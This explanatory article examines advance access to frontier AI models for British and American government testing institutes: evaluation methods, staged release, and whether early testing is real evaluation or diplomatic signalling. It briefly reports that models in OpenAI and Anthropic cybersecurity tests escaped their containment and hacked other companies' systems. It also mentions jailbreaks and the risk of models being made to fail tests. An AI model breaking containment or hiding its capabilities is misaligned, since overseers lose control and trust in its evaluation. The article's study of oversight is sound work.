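# Advance Access to Frontier AI Models for Allied Governments' Safety Institutes

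## How a frontier model reaches a foreign government's testers

Advance access is permission for an outside body to use an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its public release. Several AI developers, most of them American, give government testers, including those of other countries, advance access to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Most of the public record is about the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to test their most advanced systems.

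AISI is a safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Not all safety institutes have "safety" in their names. Ten of them had joined an international network by November 2024, according to *Our First Year*, an account of AISI's beginnings by its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung.

Most of the work is evaluation, which tests what a model can do and how well its safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, stop it from giving harmful help. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described four methods. Testers first put large sets of questions to the model automatically, which gives a broad but shallow picture. Experts then spend time trying to get dangerous help from the model or break its safeguards, which is known as red-teaming. In human uplift studies, people attempt a harmful task with the model's help, and testers compare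 the results with what people can do using existing tools such as internet search. Agent evaluations measure what the model can do over many steps with tools such as a web browser.

### The two institutes and their names

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, launched the AI Safety Institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had one AI researcher in June 2023. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 and kept its initials.

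The EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute* (2025) dates the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) to 2023. The institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The renamed centre stayed within NIST. Carvao (2025) saw the announcement as a change of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation".

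CAISI took its third name in autumn 2026. At the end of September President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that agencies have followed the order unevenly, but CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The exact date of the change is unclear. The centre still used its old name on 23 July, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study of a Chinese model. By 28 October FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described the centre as "recently renamed", and NIST was still using the new name in late November, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating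 SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

Little besides the centre's name seems to have changed. In June 2025 NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and research on "commercial AI systems". The centre's current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has the same description but with "commercial SI systems" instead. Trump's order defines Super Intelligence by reference to the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. Nearly all the centre's published evaluations still use the name CAISI.

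### Why a government asks and a developer agrees

Britain tests American models because people around the world use them once they are released. Ilott and Leung concluded that no country can make AI safe on its own. A government that does no testing has to rely on what the developer reports in its system card, the document on tests and safeguards that accompanies a release. It may also have little time to react. In one early AISI exercise, language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

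AISI is not a regulator and has no say over release, so Britain's options after a bad result are less obvious. AISI can warn the developer and the parts of government that would have to deal with the consequences, such as those responsible for cyber defence. Ministers can use the findings to decide whether to legislate. A few weeks' notice is of some use in each case.

Participation is largely voluntary for the developer, which risks a leaked secret, a delayed launch or an embarrassing finding. In return, the company gets a second check from people who may know things it doesn't. AISI's advisory board in 2024 included the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and few companies have comparable contacts with people whose job is to track hostile states and criminals. Flaws are also cheaper to fix if testers find them before release than if users find them afterwards.

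Developers also have political reasons to accept government testing. Those that agreed to it in 2023 said they aimed to support public trust in AI safety. OpenAI has since made support for such testing a policy position, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can carry out pre-deployment evaluations, meaning tests before public release. A company that expects governments to regulate it, or to buy from it, has good reason to appear cooperative. That motive would be just as strong if the tests never found anything, so a developer's willingness to be tested is poor evidence of the tests' value.

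### How the practice began

The practice goes back to the second day of the Bletchley Park summit. Twenty-eight countries had signed a general declaration on AI safety there, and a smaller group of 11 countries also agreed with leading developers, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, to collaborate on safety evaluations. AISI later wrote that the parties "recognised the importance of collaborating" on tests of the next generation of models, which is not a promise to hand over a particular model by a particular date.

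The first test followed within months. Early in 2024 the chancellor, Britain's finance minister, announced in the Budget that the AI Safety Institute (AISI) had tested a frontier model before its deployment. AISI repeated this in May without naming the model or giving results. Its first technical blog post, also from May, gave results only for models already on the market, including the finding that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a model's refusals, could defeat the safeguards.

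Donelan and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had meanwhile signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024, a written statement that their two institutes intended to work together on testing. It was first visibly used in June, when the American company Anthropic gave AISI its new model Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. AISI tested the model and shared the results with US AISI.

By November 2024 AISI had evaluated 16 models. Ilott and Leung did not say how many were unreleased at the time, so the figure measures the institute's activity more than its advance access.

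### The stages of a release

By autumn 2026, a powerful American model could pass through five stages on its way to the public. No rule fixes the order, and a model may skip some stages. Giving a model to one group after another, instead of to everyone at once, is called staged release.

The process starts inside the company that develops the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes three phases: research, in which staff keep the model in a sealed computing environment; internal deployment, in which employees use it under close monitoring; and external deployment. Before external deployment, the developer measures the model against its own danger thresholds. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines such a model as one that, with suitable tools and access,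 can find previously unknown security holes and devise attacks on many well-defended systems without a human directing the individual steps.

This first stage can itself be dangerous. OpenAI ran internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards to see the models' full ability, and models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Any outside institute that runs similar tests must also contain the models, and a developer has reason to ask how it will do so.

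The developer's own government comes next. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets the US terms. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides using classified tests of cyber capability. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model. All of this is voluntary, and Trump expressly ruled out reading it as a licensing scheme. In a separate, unclassified role, CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

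Outsiders can see little of how this stage works. The administration finalized the detailed framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside party to catch mistakes.

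The foreign institute comes third. The executive order contains no provision for allied governments, and when they get access has depended on the developers and the White House. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House wanted its own review to come before any British test. By 12 October, it had reportedly dropped its request that developers withhold new models (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

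At this point the institute can use the model for a limited time, called the testing window, on terms that vary from one release to the next. An institute cannot test every model, so in 2024 AISI chose models by their likely danger, which it estimated from factors such as the computing power used to train each model and how widely available it would be.

The AI Safety Institute mainly provides feedback to the developer. It does not guarantee that this feedback is accurate, does not declare any system "safe", and leaves the release decision to the company. It publishes a selection of its results and withholds those sensitive for commercial or security reasons. It also keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can prepare a model for the test. This precaution is sensible, but it means outsiders can check only part of the work.

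Vetted partners come fourth. Under the American order, the government helps choose them, and the aim is to let operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences before attackers have the same tools. In July 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was in practice dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Federation of American Scientists found no public criteria for who qualifies.

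Finally, the developer releases the model to the public, usually with a system card. From that day an institute can test the model without special permission, and both institutes do test released models. CAISI, for example, assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 with weights anyone can download. Advance access therefore gives an institute only an earlier start and whatever the developer opens to testers but not to customers.

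### Evaluation or signalling

Early access may produce evaluations that matter, or it may mostly show that a company and two governments are on good terms. The evidence should differ between the two cases. Someone would learn something new from a meaningful evaluation, early enough to act on it, whereas mere signalling would have its effect through the announcement, whatever the testers found.

| What to look at | Signs of meaningful evaluation | Signs of mere signalling |
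|---|---|---|
| Timing | Findings arrive while the developer can still change the model, the safeguards or the release date | Access begins when the launch can no longer move |
| Access | Testers get more than customers do, such as a helpful-only model, which has no trained refusals | Testers get the same product as customers |
| Tests | The institute writes its own and keeps them from the developer | The institute repeats public tests or the developer's own |
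| Publication | Reports contain numbers, limitations and unwelcome results | A statement records that testing took place |
| Effect | The developer identifies a flaw that the testers found and explains what it changed | The institute's name appears in the system card and nothing follows |
| Choice of models | Access follows the likely danger of the model | Access follows summits and the state of relations between governments |

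The row on tests matters because a model can do well on a test if its training included the questions. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a chemistry test with the American centre, made this point to FedScoop when he argued that governments need tests no model has seen.

The terms of the work also matter, especially who settles disagreements and who decides on publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, has protocols on scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication for four private outside organisations that examine its systems. Similar terms for a government institute would be some evidence that it is doing real evaluation.

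Some of these signs are easy to misread. An institute may publish nothing because what it found is too dangerous to print. A model may be released unchanged because testers found nothing wrong with it, and a test that pleases diplomats can still be a good test. A developer's statement that testers prompted a fix is weaker evidence than it seems, because thanking them is good publicity. The evidence is much stronger when the institute independently describes the same flaw and confirms that the fix worked.

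## The case that early access produces useful evaluations

AISI, the British government and several developers argue that testing a model before release is useful in practice. Their first reason is that a company that has spent heavily on a model and wants to launch it before its rivals has a conflict of interest, which makes it a poor judge of how dangerous the model is. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Sunak said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

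### Who judges the model

The government made this case more fully when it founded the institute, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The paper said that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, with no common standard and no way for outsiders to verify the results.

A company's own evaluations can mislead even when nobody lies, because evaluators choose which dangers to look for and how hard to look, and those choices largely decide what they find. A model that fails a hacking test may be bad at hacking, or the testers may have given it poor instructions and no tools. Getting a model to show its full ability, which is called elicitation, takes time and skill, and a company in a hurry has little reason to do more of it than it must.

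An outside institute can choose to test different risks. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, lists this freedom among the benefits of independence. AISI also described preparing its tests and a draft of the report before its staff receive the model. Its stated aim was to leave time for checking, but preparing early also makes it harder to explain away an awkward result later.

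This independence is incomplete, because AISI needs the company's goodwill to see its next model. The conflict of interest shows that someone outside the company should do the testing, but not that it has to be a government. A private organisation might do the job, and OpenAI already lets four of them examine its systems.

### What a state knows

The department said in 2023 that only governments can run national security evaluations, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. AISI later explained that this knowledge is used in risk modelling, in which its staff try to map how something a model can do, such as writing a certain kind of code, could lead to harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. Detailed risk modelling often requires secret information about methods of attack and the people who might use them.

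If an intelligence service knows that a group trying to make a toxin keeps failing at one step, a government learns far more about the danger by testing whether the model can help with that step than by giving it a general chemistry exam. AISI also tries to match its tests to the likely attacker. If the concern is amateurs, the testers should write prompts as an amateur would.

AISI has the contacts to bring secret knowledge into its tests. Adam Beaumont, who served as its interim director, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, according to the AI Security Institute. The UK government's factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025) adds that the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies work closely with AISI. Outsiders cannot judge how much secret knowledge the tests contain, because AISI keeps the tests confidential too.

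Results that depend on secret knowledge can also be harder to share with the company, because its staff may not have clearance to hear them. In October 2024, AISI was still working out how to tell developers about findings that might be relevant to national security.

### Repair before release

Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, told the Doha Forum on 5 December 2026 that "released models cannot be recalled". She asked developers to let independent testers examine their models before release. *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026) describes the request as addressed to developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai".

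Metreweli's point is literally true of open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. It is less true of a model that customers use through the company's servers, because the company can add a filter or withdraw the model. But by then attackers may already have found the flaw, and customers may already rely on the model.

The argument is therefore strongest for open-weight models, and several of the most capable come from Chinese companies. In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Reuters that AISI had advance access to almost every frontier model developed by Western companies, but he did not claim the same for Chinese models.

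Specialists at the AI Security Institute (AISI) look for ways around the safeguards of the models they can access, and report them so that the developer can block those attacks before public release. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives this as one of two purposes of the work, along with informing governments about AI's risks.

Some developers have publicly endorsed the arrangement. The lawyer Tom Whittaker writes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI reported on their voluntary work with the British and American institutes in 2025. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute announced a partnership with Microsoft that covers dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

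A test shortly before launch still comes too late to prevent some accidents. At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Outsiders would have to examine a model, and how the company contains it, much earlier to prevent that kind of harm.

### Warning for governments

Governments can benefit even if the developer changes nothing. AISI's founding mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and the department hoped its evaluations would act as an early warning system. It also planned to share results, when it was safe, with other countries where people would use the models.

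A useful warning has to come before a model can do something dangerous, so AISI wants its tests to show how close a model is to a threshold. Its testers can break a hard task into steps and give credit for each one. If one model completes four steps out of ten and its successor completes seven, the government can see that models are getting closer to a dangerous capability. A pass-or-fail test would miss this change because both models would fail.

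Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a good example of what early access can add. Anthropic withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. The Star reported that security experts cited the findings widely. Network defenders therefore had an assessment from outside Anthropic of a model that most of them could not try.

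AISI's warnings also reach the prime minister. On 29 November 2026 its directors wrote to Andy Burnham about the pace of AI development (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read from the letter at a parliamentary hearing the next day, and Byrne (2026) published a transcript of the hearing in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors believed, though with great uncertainty, that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

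Burnham called AISI "a global asset" and said that its advice, along with conversations with developers and other leaders, prompted his call for international rules. This is good evidence that ministers listen to the institute, but weaker evidence for the value of advance access. The passages he read were about the general direction of AI, and AISI could have reached the same view from released models and its contacts in the companies.

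### Why a voluntary tester might see more

Some of AISI's supporters would keep its access voluntary. In 2023 the department wanted AISI to become a "trusted intermediary". Developers had no clear way to tell the government what they knew, and competition law and trade secrets limited what they could tell each other.

Much of what testers need would be hard to require by law. AISI has asked for regular technical discussions with the staff who know a model best, and for the results of the company's own tests. A company can meet a legal demand with a file that its lawyers have vetted. Its engineers may be more willing to mention a problem they only partly understand to people who cannot fine the company or block a model's launch. AISI tries to earn companies' trust by protecting their secrets. It uses code names for the main developers and for each pre-release test, and limits information to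 staff who need it.

The comparison with regulators can also support making access mandatory. Metreweli wants independent evaluation to become an established requirement, and she pointed to aircraft and medicines. Medicines regulators see a great deal of confidential data because companies must hand it over before they can sell a drug. In November 2024, AISI leaders Ilott and Leung welcomed the government's plan to give the institute a legal basis, calling it a critical step towards the "power and independence" the institute needed.

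A company that shows testers a lot may also insist on controlling what they publish. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about its safety work. He did not name the evaluator.

Ministers have mostly defended the voluntary system on other grounds. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory testing, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, so Britain could lose access to the technology if it legislated alone. That argument rests on Britain's weak bargaining position and would hold even if a regulator saw more than AISI does. Narayan was less firm in August, when he said Britain would consider regulation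 if voluntary testing no longer protected the public well enough.

The claim that trust opens more doors than law is plausible, but Britain has no dedicated AI regulator with which to compare AISI.

### Tests without certificates

AISI does not declare any model safe. It explained in October 2024 that the science was "too nascent" for evaluations to serve as certification. A month later, Ilott and Leung wrote that the tests were not "government safety certificates".

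The main difficulty is elicitation. AISI admitted that it was far from being able to claim that it could draw out everything a determined attacker might. Users can also make a model more capable after release by training it further or connecting it to new tools. AISI raised the possibility that someone might manipulate future systems to fail particular tests, which would hide what they can do.

Because of this, a test result is more reliable when it reveals a danger than when it reveals none. If testers get a model to carry out an attack, it can do so, at least under the conditions of the test. If they fail, a more skilled team might still succeed. Similarly, one working jailbreak proves that the safeguards can be bypassed, while a week without finding one is much weaker evidence that they can't. Certifying a model as safe would mean relying on these failures to find anything, but fixing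 flaws and warning of dangers require only the discoveries. Supporters can therefore accept AISI's modesty about its science and still think the tests worthwhile.

Comparison between models is useful for the same reason. AISI runs its tests on public models and compares new models' results with theirs, or with human performance. A large jump in scores is a reason to investigate further, even if nobody knows the upper limit of the new model's abilities. The comparison is rough because a model may score higher just because testers spent more effort on it.

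Withholding certificates also leaves responsibility with the developer, which might otherwise point to the government's approval after an accident. The public may still take "tested by AISI" as a pass. The government has encouraged a generous reading of the institute's work. Its 2025 factsheet openly included signalling alongside the practical purposes, describing the work as "visible proof" of Britain's commitment to responsible AI development.

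AISI was no more confident about safety by late 2026. Its directors warned Burnham in a letter that current safety methods have "significant limitations", and said they saw no reliable proof that those methods would work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

### A friendly case for needing access less

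*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 17 November 2026) argued that AISI should depend less on seeing models early. Cavanaugh and Camilleri nonetheless support the institute, which they called "highly effective". They credited it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities during pre-deployment evaluations, building tools that others use, and recruiting skilled people on less than private-sector pay.

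Only the vulnerabilities bear directly on advance access, and for those Cavanaugh and Camilleri relied on the annual report of AISI's own department. The number of models tested is no better a measure of value. CEPA, an American think tank, puts it at more than 30 in *Britain sets AI safety standards* and maintains that governments and industry depend on the results, but the number doesn't show what anyone did with them.

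Cavanaugh and Camilleri worry that AISI's work depends on access that companies can withdraw. The White House's request in September 2026 interrupted that access for 17 days. Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Narayan promised in October that testing before release would continue. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute can no longer count on early access.

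They propose that AISI do more to support private companies that test AI. Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, already has users in other national institutes and could become the industry standard. AISI could also help set requirements for British firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service could then certify the firms that met them, which would avoid the problem of certifying models. Ministers would first have to widen AISI's remit.

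Another proposal is to do more research on neglected subjects, such as ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain could act as an honest broker here because AISI belongs to neither AI superpower. They accept that less testing before release would free up staff, but warn against spreading them too thinly. AISI has annual funding of £80 million and could not simply add all this to its present work.

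These plans would give AISI work that no company or foreign government could suspend. They would not replace early access, because even with better software and certified testers, AISI could not warn the government about a model that no outsider has seen.

### What would have to be true

The repair argument holds only if AISI finds flaws that the developer's own staff missed. Confirming the developer's results has some value as a check, but much less. Testers also need a helpful-only model, because with a model that refuses requests they may measure refusals instead of abilities. They need enough time as well. In 2024 AISI expected a quick automated round to take one to two weeks, including the report, and the deepest tests to take several weeks. Finally, the developer must be willing to act on the findings.

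The warning argument relies less on the company and more on the British state, because the notice is of little use unless officials understand the results and act on them before release day.

Both arguments also depend on companies continuing to grant access after unfavorable reports. If a company could respond to a harsh report by withholding its next model, AISI would have a reason to soften its findings. The best evidence against that worry would be a company giving AISI early access to its next model, on equally good terms, after a damaging report on the previous one.

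## The case that early access is mostly diplomatic signalling

Critics of early access think that AISI's dependence on the companies' goodwill undermines the whole arrangement. The bluntest critic, an adviser to ControlAI, a group that wants to ban superintelligence, argues in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* that neither AISI nor the private testing organisations METR and Apollo Research are independent. The companies decide whether and when testers get a model, and what confidentiality terms they must accept. Insiders reportedly told the adviser that they could not criticise the companies in public without losing access. The adviser thinks these testers mostly help the companies "with their PR".

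The AI Safety Institute (AISI) called itself "an independent evaluator" in 2024, and the essay's evidence against this claim mostly concerns other organisations. The insiders it quotes are anonymous and may not have worked for AISI. METR's chief executive did say on the record that confidentiality agreements had left METR without formal authority to alert anyone to a worrying result. AISI is better placed to raise such a warning because it shares unpublished work with other parts of government.

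The essay also objects to the overlap in staff between AISI and AI companies. Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and other senior staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early backer of Anthropic, though The Star reported that he sold his stake after joining. One reader commented that financial regulators also hire from the firms they watch, because few other people understand the work, and thought the fear of losing access was a much better criticism.

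That fear has not kept AISI quiet. By May 2026 it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The head of its red team, Xander Davies, told reporters that his staff had needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. OpenAI did not end the relationship over this, and in October the British government still expected to test OpenAI's models before release. However, the reporters also watched Davies's colleagues extract a recipe for anthrax from a chatbot that they agreed not to name, citing safety. That is a fair reason, but withholding the name also spared the company some embarrassment.

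An alarming result need not offend the developer. CEPA notes AISI's warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. Anthropic had withheld Mythos for much the same reason, so the warning supported the company's account. AISI would show more independence by publishing a result that contradicted a developer. If it softened its findings, outsiders would struggle to notice, because the only trace might be a milder adjective or a missing test.

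### Credit before the first test

Governments and companies can take credit for testing before any testing has happened. A week after the Bletchley Park summit, a government statement to Parliament called the agreement on testing before release "truly a game changer", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). In December 2023 a House of Commons committee asked Donelan whether she planned an AI bill. She said no, and cited the "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing" among the things the government was doing instead.

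In April 2024, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given AISI access to a model before release, while Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* relayed some of the companies' replies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before deployment "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Anthropic had just released Claude 3, described in the newsletter as the most powerful public language model, without first letting AISI test it. A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to follow American rules. Others in the industry worried about leaked trade secrets and slower launches.

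It is unclear whether the companies ever made a promise, though neither Clark nor Meta's spokesperson denied making one. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, told MPs that nine leading developers had agreed to work with governments on such tests. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the blog AI Lab Watch, suspected that press and government reports of a commitment were mistaken. In a footnote to his post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, he traced them to a summit session whose published record contained no specific commitments. Some readers of the newsletter thought the companies had probably made a verbal agreement and then broken its spirit.

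If Stein-Perlman is right, some of the blame shifts from the companies to the ministers, who had presented a vague statement as a landmark deal. Either way, the announcement came well before the access it described.

But Politico's report covers only the first months. Anthropic gave AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June. The institute also recorded "several pre-deployment tests" in a text written before it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Companies and testers may have needed time to work out how to share an unreleased model safely, which would fit Clark's complaint.

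### Shallow access

Stein-Perlman's larger objection was to the depth of access. He argued in May 2024 that testers should get deeper access than customers, ideally to a helpful-only model that they can train further. If testers have only the customers' version and fail to get dangerous help from it, that result means little, because users will have far more time and may find better techniques later.

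By this standard even Google DeepMind had done little. It had shared Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro with outside groups that apparently included AISI. But both models still had their safety training, and the testers could not train them further.

In June 2024 Stein-Perlman applied the same reasoning to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. He concluded from Anthropic's model card (its term for a system card) that AISI had probably received "maximally shallow access". His first reason was that Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access. This is weak, because a company may have commercial or security reasons not to describe what it gave a government. His second reason was that the card described Anthropic's techniques for getting answers without refusals as "internal". This is better evidence, though Anthropic could have used those techniques itself and still given AISI another way around the refusals.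 Stein-Perlman presented this as an inference, and thought even shallow access was "better than nothing".

Some people in the companies doubt that outsiders add much at any depth of access. One reader of Stein-Perlman's May post recalled an employee of a leading developer saying that external evaluators were "very slow" and that the company was far better at drawing out its models' abilities. The remark is second-hand and convenient for the company, but developers know their models best. If the employee was right, a short outside test would mainly confirm what the company already knew.

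In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made a broader case against voluntary evaluation in *Safety first?*, which drew on conversations with dozens of people in industry, civil society and universities. Many of the evaluators among them thought that current practice suited companies better than the public or regulators. Testers usually worked through an application programming interface (API), which let them send prompts and read the replies but not examine the training data. Two years later, The Star reported that AISI's researchers still received no information about how developers trained their top models.

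The Ada Lovelace Institute also warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which a developer changes a model after the test. Even small changes may override the model's safety features, so the test results may reveal little about the product that the public uses. Testers can reduce this problem by repeating their tests after release. A further objection is that a model's safety also depends on the product around it and the people who use it. Laboratory tests of the model alone cannot measure that, even if repeated.

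### When Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro

The developer also chooses when access begins. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Google and other companies promised to report publicly on their models' risks and to say whether outsiders such as government institutes had taken part in testing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) judged that this also broke earlier promises, including one Google made at the White House in 2023.

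Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card with the production version. By then the company had offered the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. On 9 April Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about AISI's involvement, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development.

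Google published a short model card 22 days after the release and added a 17-page document with details of its evaluations on 28 April. The document mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them.

Sixty British parliamentarians then signed an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which the campaign group PauseAI UK published on 29 August as *Dear Sir Demis* (2025). They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to set a fixed timetable for safety reports, and to name all outside testers and give the exact dates of their work.

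Google DeepMind replied in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) that it was keeping its commitments, and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI" as part of its development process. Google also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 with AISI only after 25 March, although most readers would take the company's reply to mean that AISI had tested the model before release.

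This is the sceptics' best example, because Google used AISI's name to defend its safety record even though AISI had not seen the model before the public did. Google could answer that an experimental release is still part of development and that AISI's findings might have improved the finished version, but those improvements would not have helped the people already using the model.

The lapse seems to have been temporary. A parliamentary question in January 2026 was based on the premise that Google DeepMind had given AISI its next major model, Gemini 3, before deployment. The letter may have influenced this, or Google may have planned to share the model anyway.

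### What ministers will not say

Parliament has tried several times to find out what AISI tests. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (May 2024) noted that Donelan had not told MPs which unreleased models AISI would test. The committee asked the government to list the models AISI had tested before release, summarise the findings, report any changes developers had made or refused to make, and name any company that had denied access. Its chair, Greg Clark, repeated the demand to name companies in the committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reported that the technology department did not reply when asked whether it had tested all the models it was promised.

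The next government told the committee in January 2025 that it could not publish many details of AISI's work with developers because they were commercially sensitive, according to Whittaker's summary in *Governance of AI*. In October, Narayan gave the total number of models tested before or after deployment but did not name any of them (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)).

The more specific question, about Gemini 3, was whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI equivalent access to their latest models before release. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan replied on 14 January 2026 that the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models it is testing or can access, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that AISI aims to publish results where possible.

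Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because a list of unreleased models would reveal companies' plans, and describing a weak safeguard before the developer has fixed it could help attackers. Silence also doesn't mean that no test took place. Google said nothing for months about AISI and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but AISI had received the model, though late.

These reasons are weaker once a model is public. The January question was about models that companies had already released, and a yes or no answer would not have revealed a flaw or a launch date. The answer might have embarrassed a company that had refused access, which a government that relies on companies' goodwill would want to avoid.

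Ministers have also been more forthcoming when the news is good. In May 2026 Narayan told the Commons that AISI was one of the only laboratories in the world to have "engaged with all the frontier companies" before deployment, and he mentioned Mythos by name (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). "Engaged with" could mean a full evaluation or just a meeting. If ministers can say this about every company, commercial sensitivity is a poor reason for refusing to say which companies gave AISI a model.

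### Reassurance without consequences

Critics also worry that the announcements falsely reassure the public. The ControlAI adviser argues that testing reverses the burden of proof, so that companies carry on until someone else shows that a model is dangerous. The adviser also argues that the public takes the testers' silence as a sign that nothing is urgently wrong. The adviser knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked, delayed or constrained.

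The Ada Lovelace Institute similarly concluded from the example of medicines that testing is meaningful only when a regulator can keep a product off the market. In 2026, Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* made much the same objection to American plans for government review, arguing that looking at a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight.

In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that AISI's analysis of models before release had not prevented xAI's chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. Narayan replied that many of the images were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law. The example is a poor test of AISI, because the institute concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and Dodds did not show that it had examined that version of Grok. But her remark supports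 the critics' point about reassurance, since even a well-informed MP seemed to expect the tests to cover much more than they do.

Defenders of evaluation answer that voluntary testing makes later legislation easier. One reader of the ControlAI adviser's essay argued that once a competent testing body exists, legislators only have to make cooperation with it compulsory. Britain has not yet done so. Donelan cited the voluntary agreement when she ruled out a bill, but the agreement was probably not the main obstacle. Britain delayed its AI legislation in early 2025, which TIME attributed to a wish to align with the Trump administration.

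## The case for testing by the developer's own government first

A developer's own government also has a claim to see a new model early. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their new models to Britain's AISI until the US government had tested them. Britain had delayed its AI legislation, but the delay did not protect the institute's access.

### Why the home government might go first

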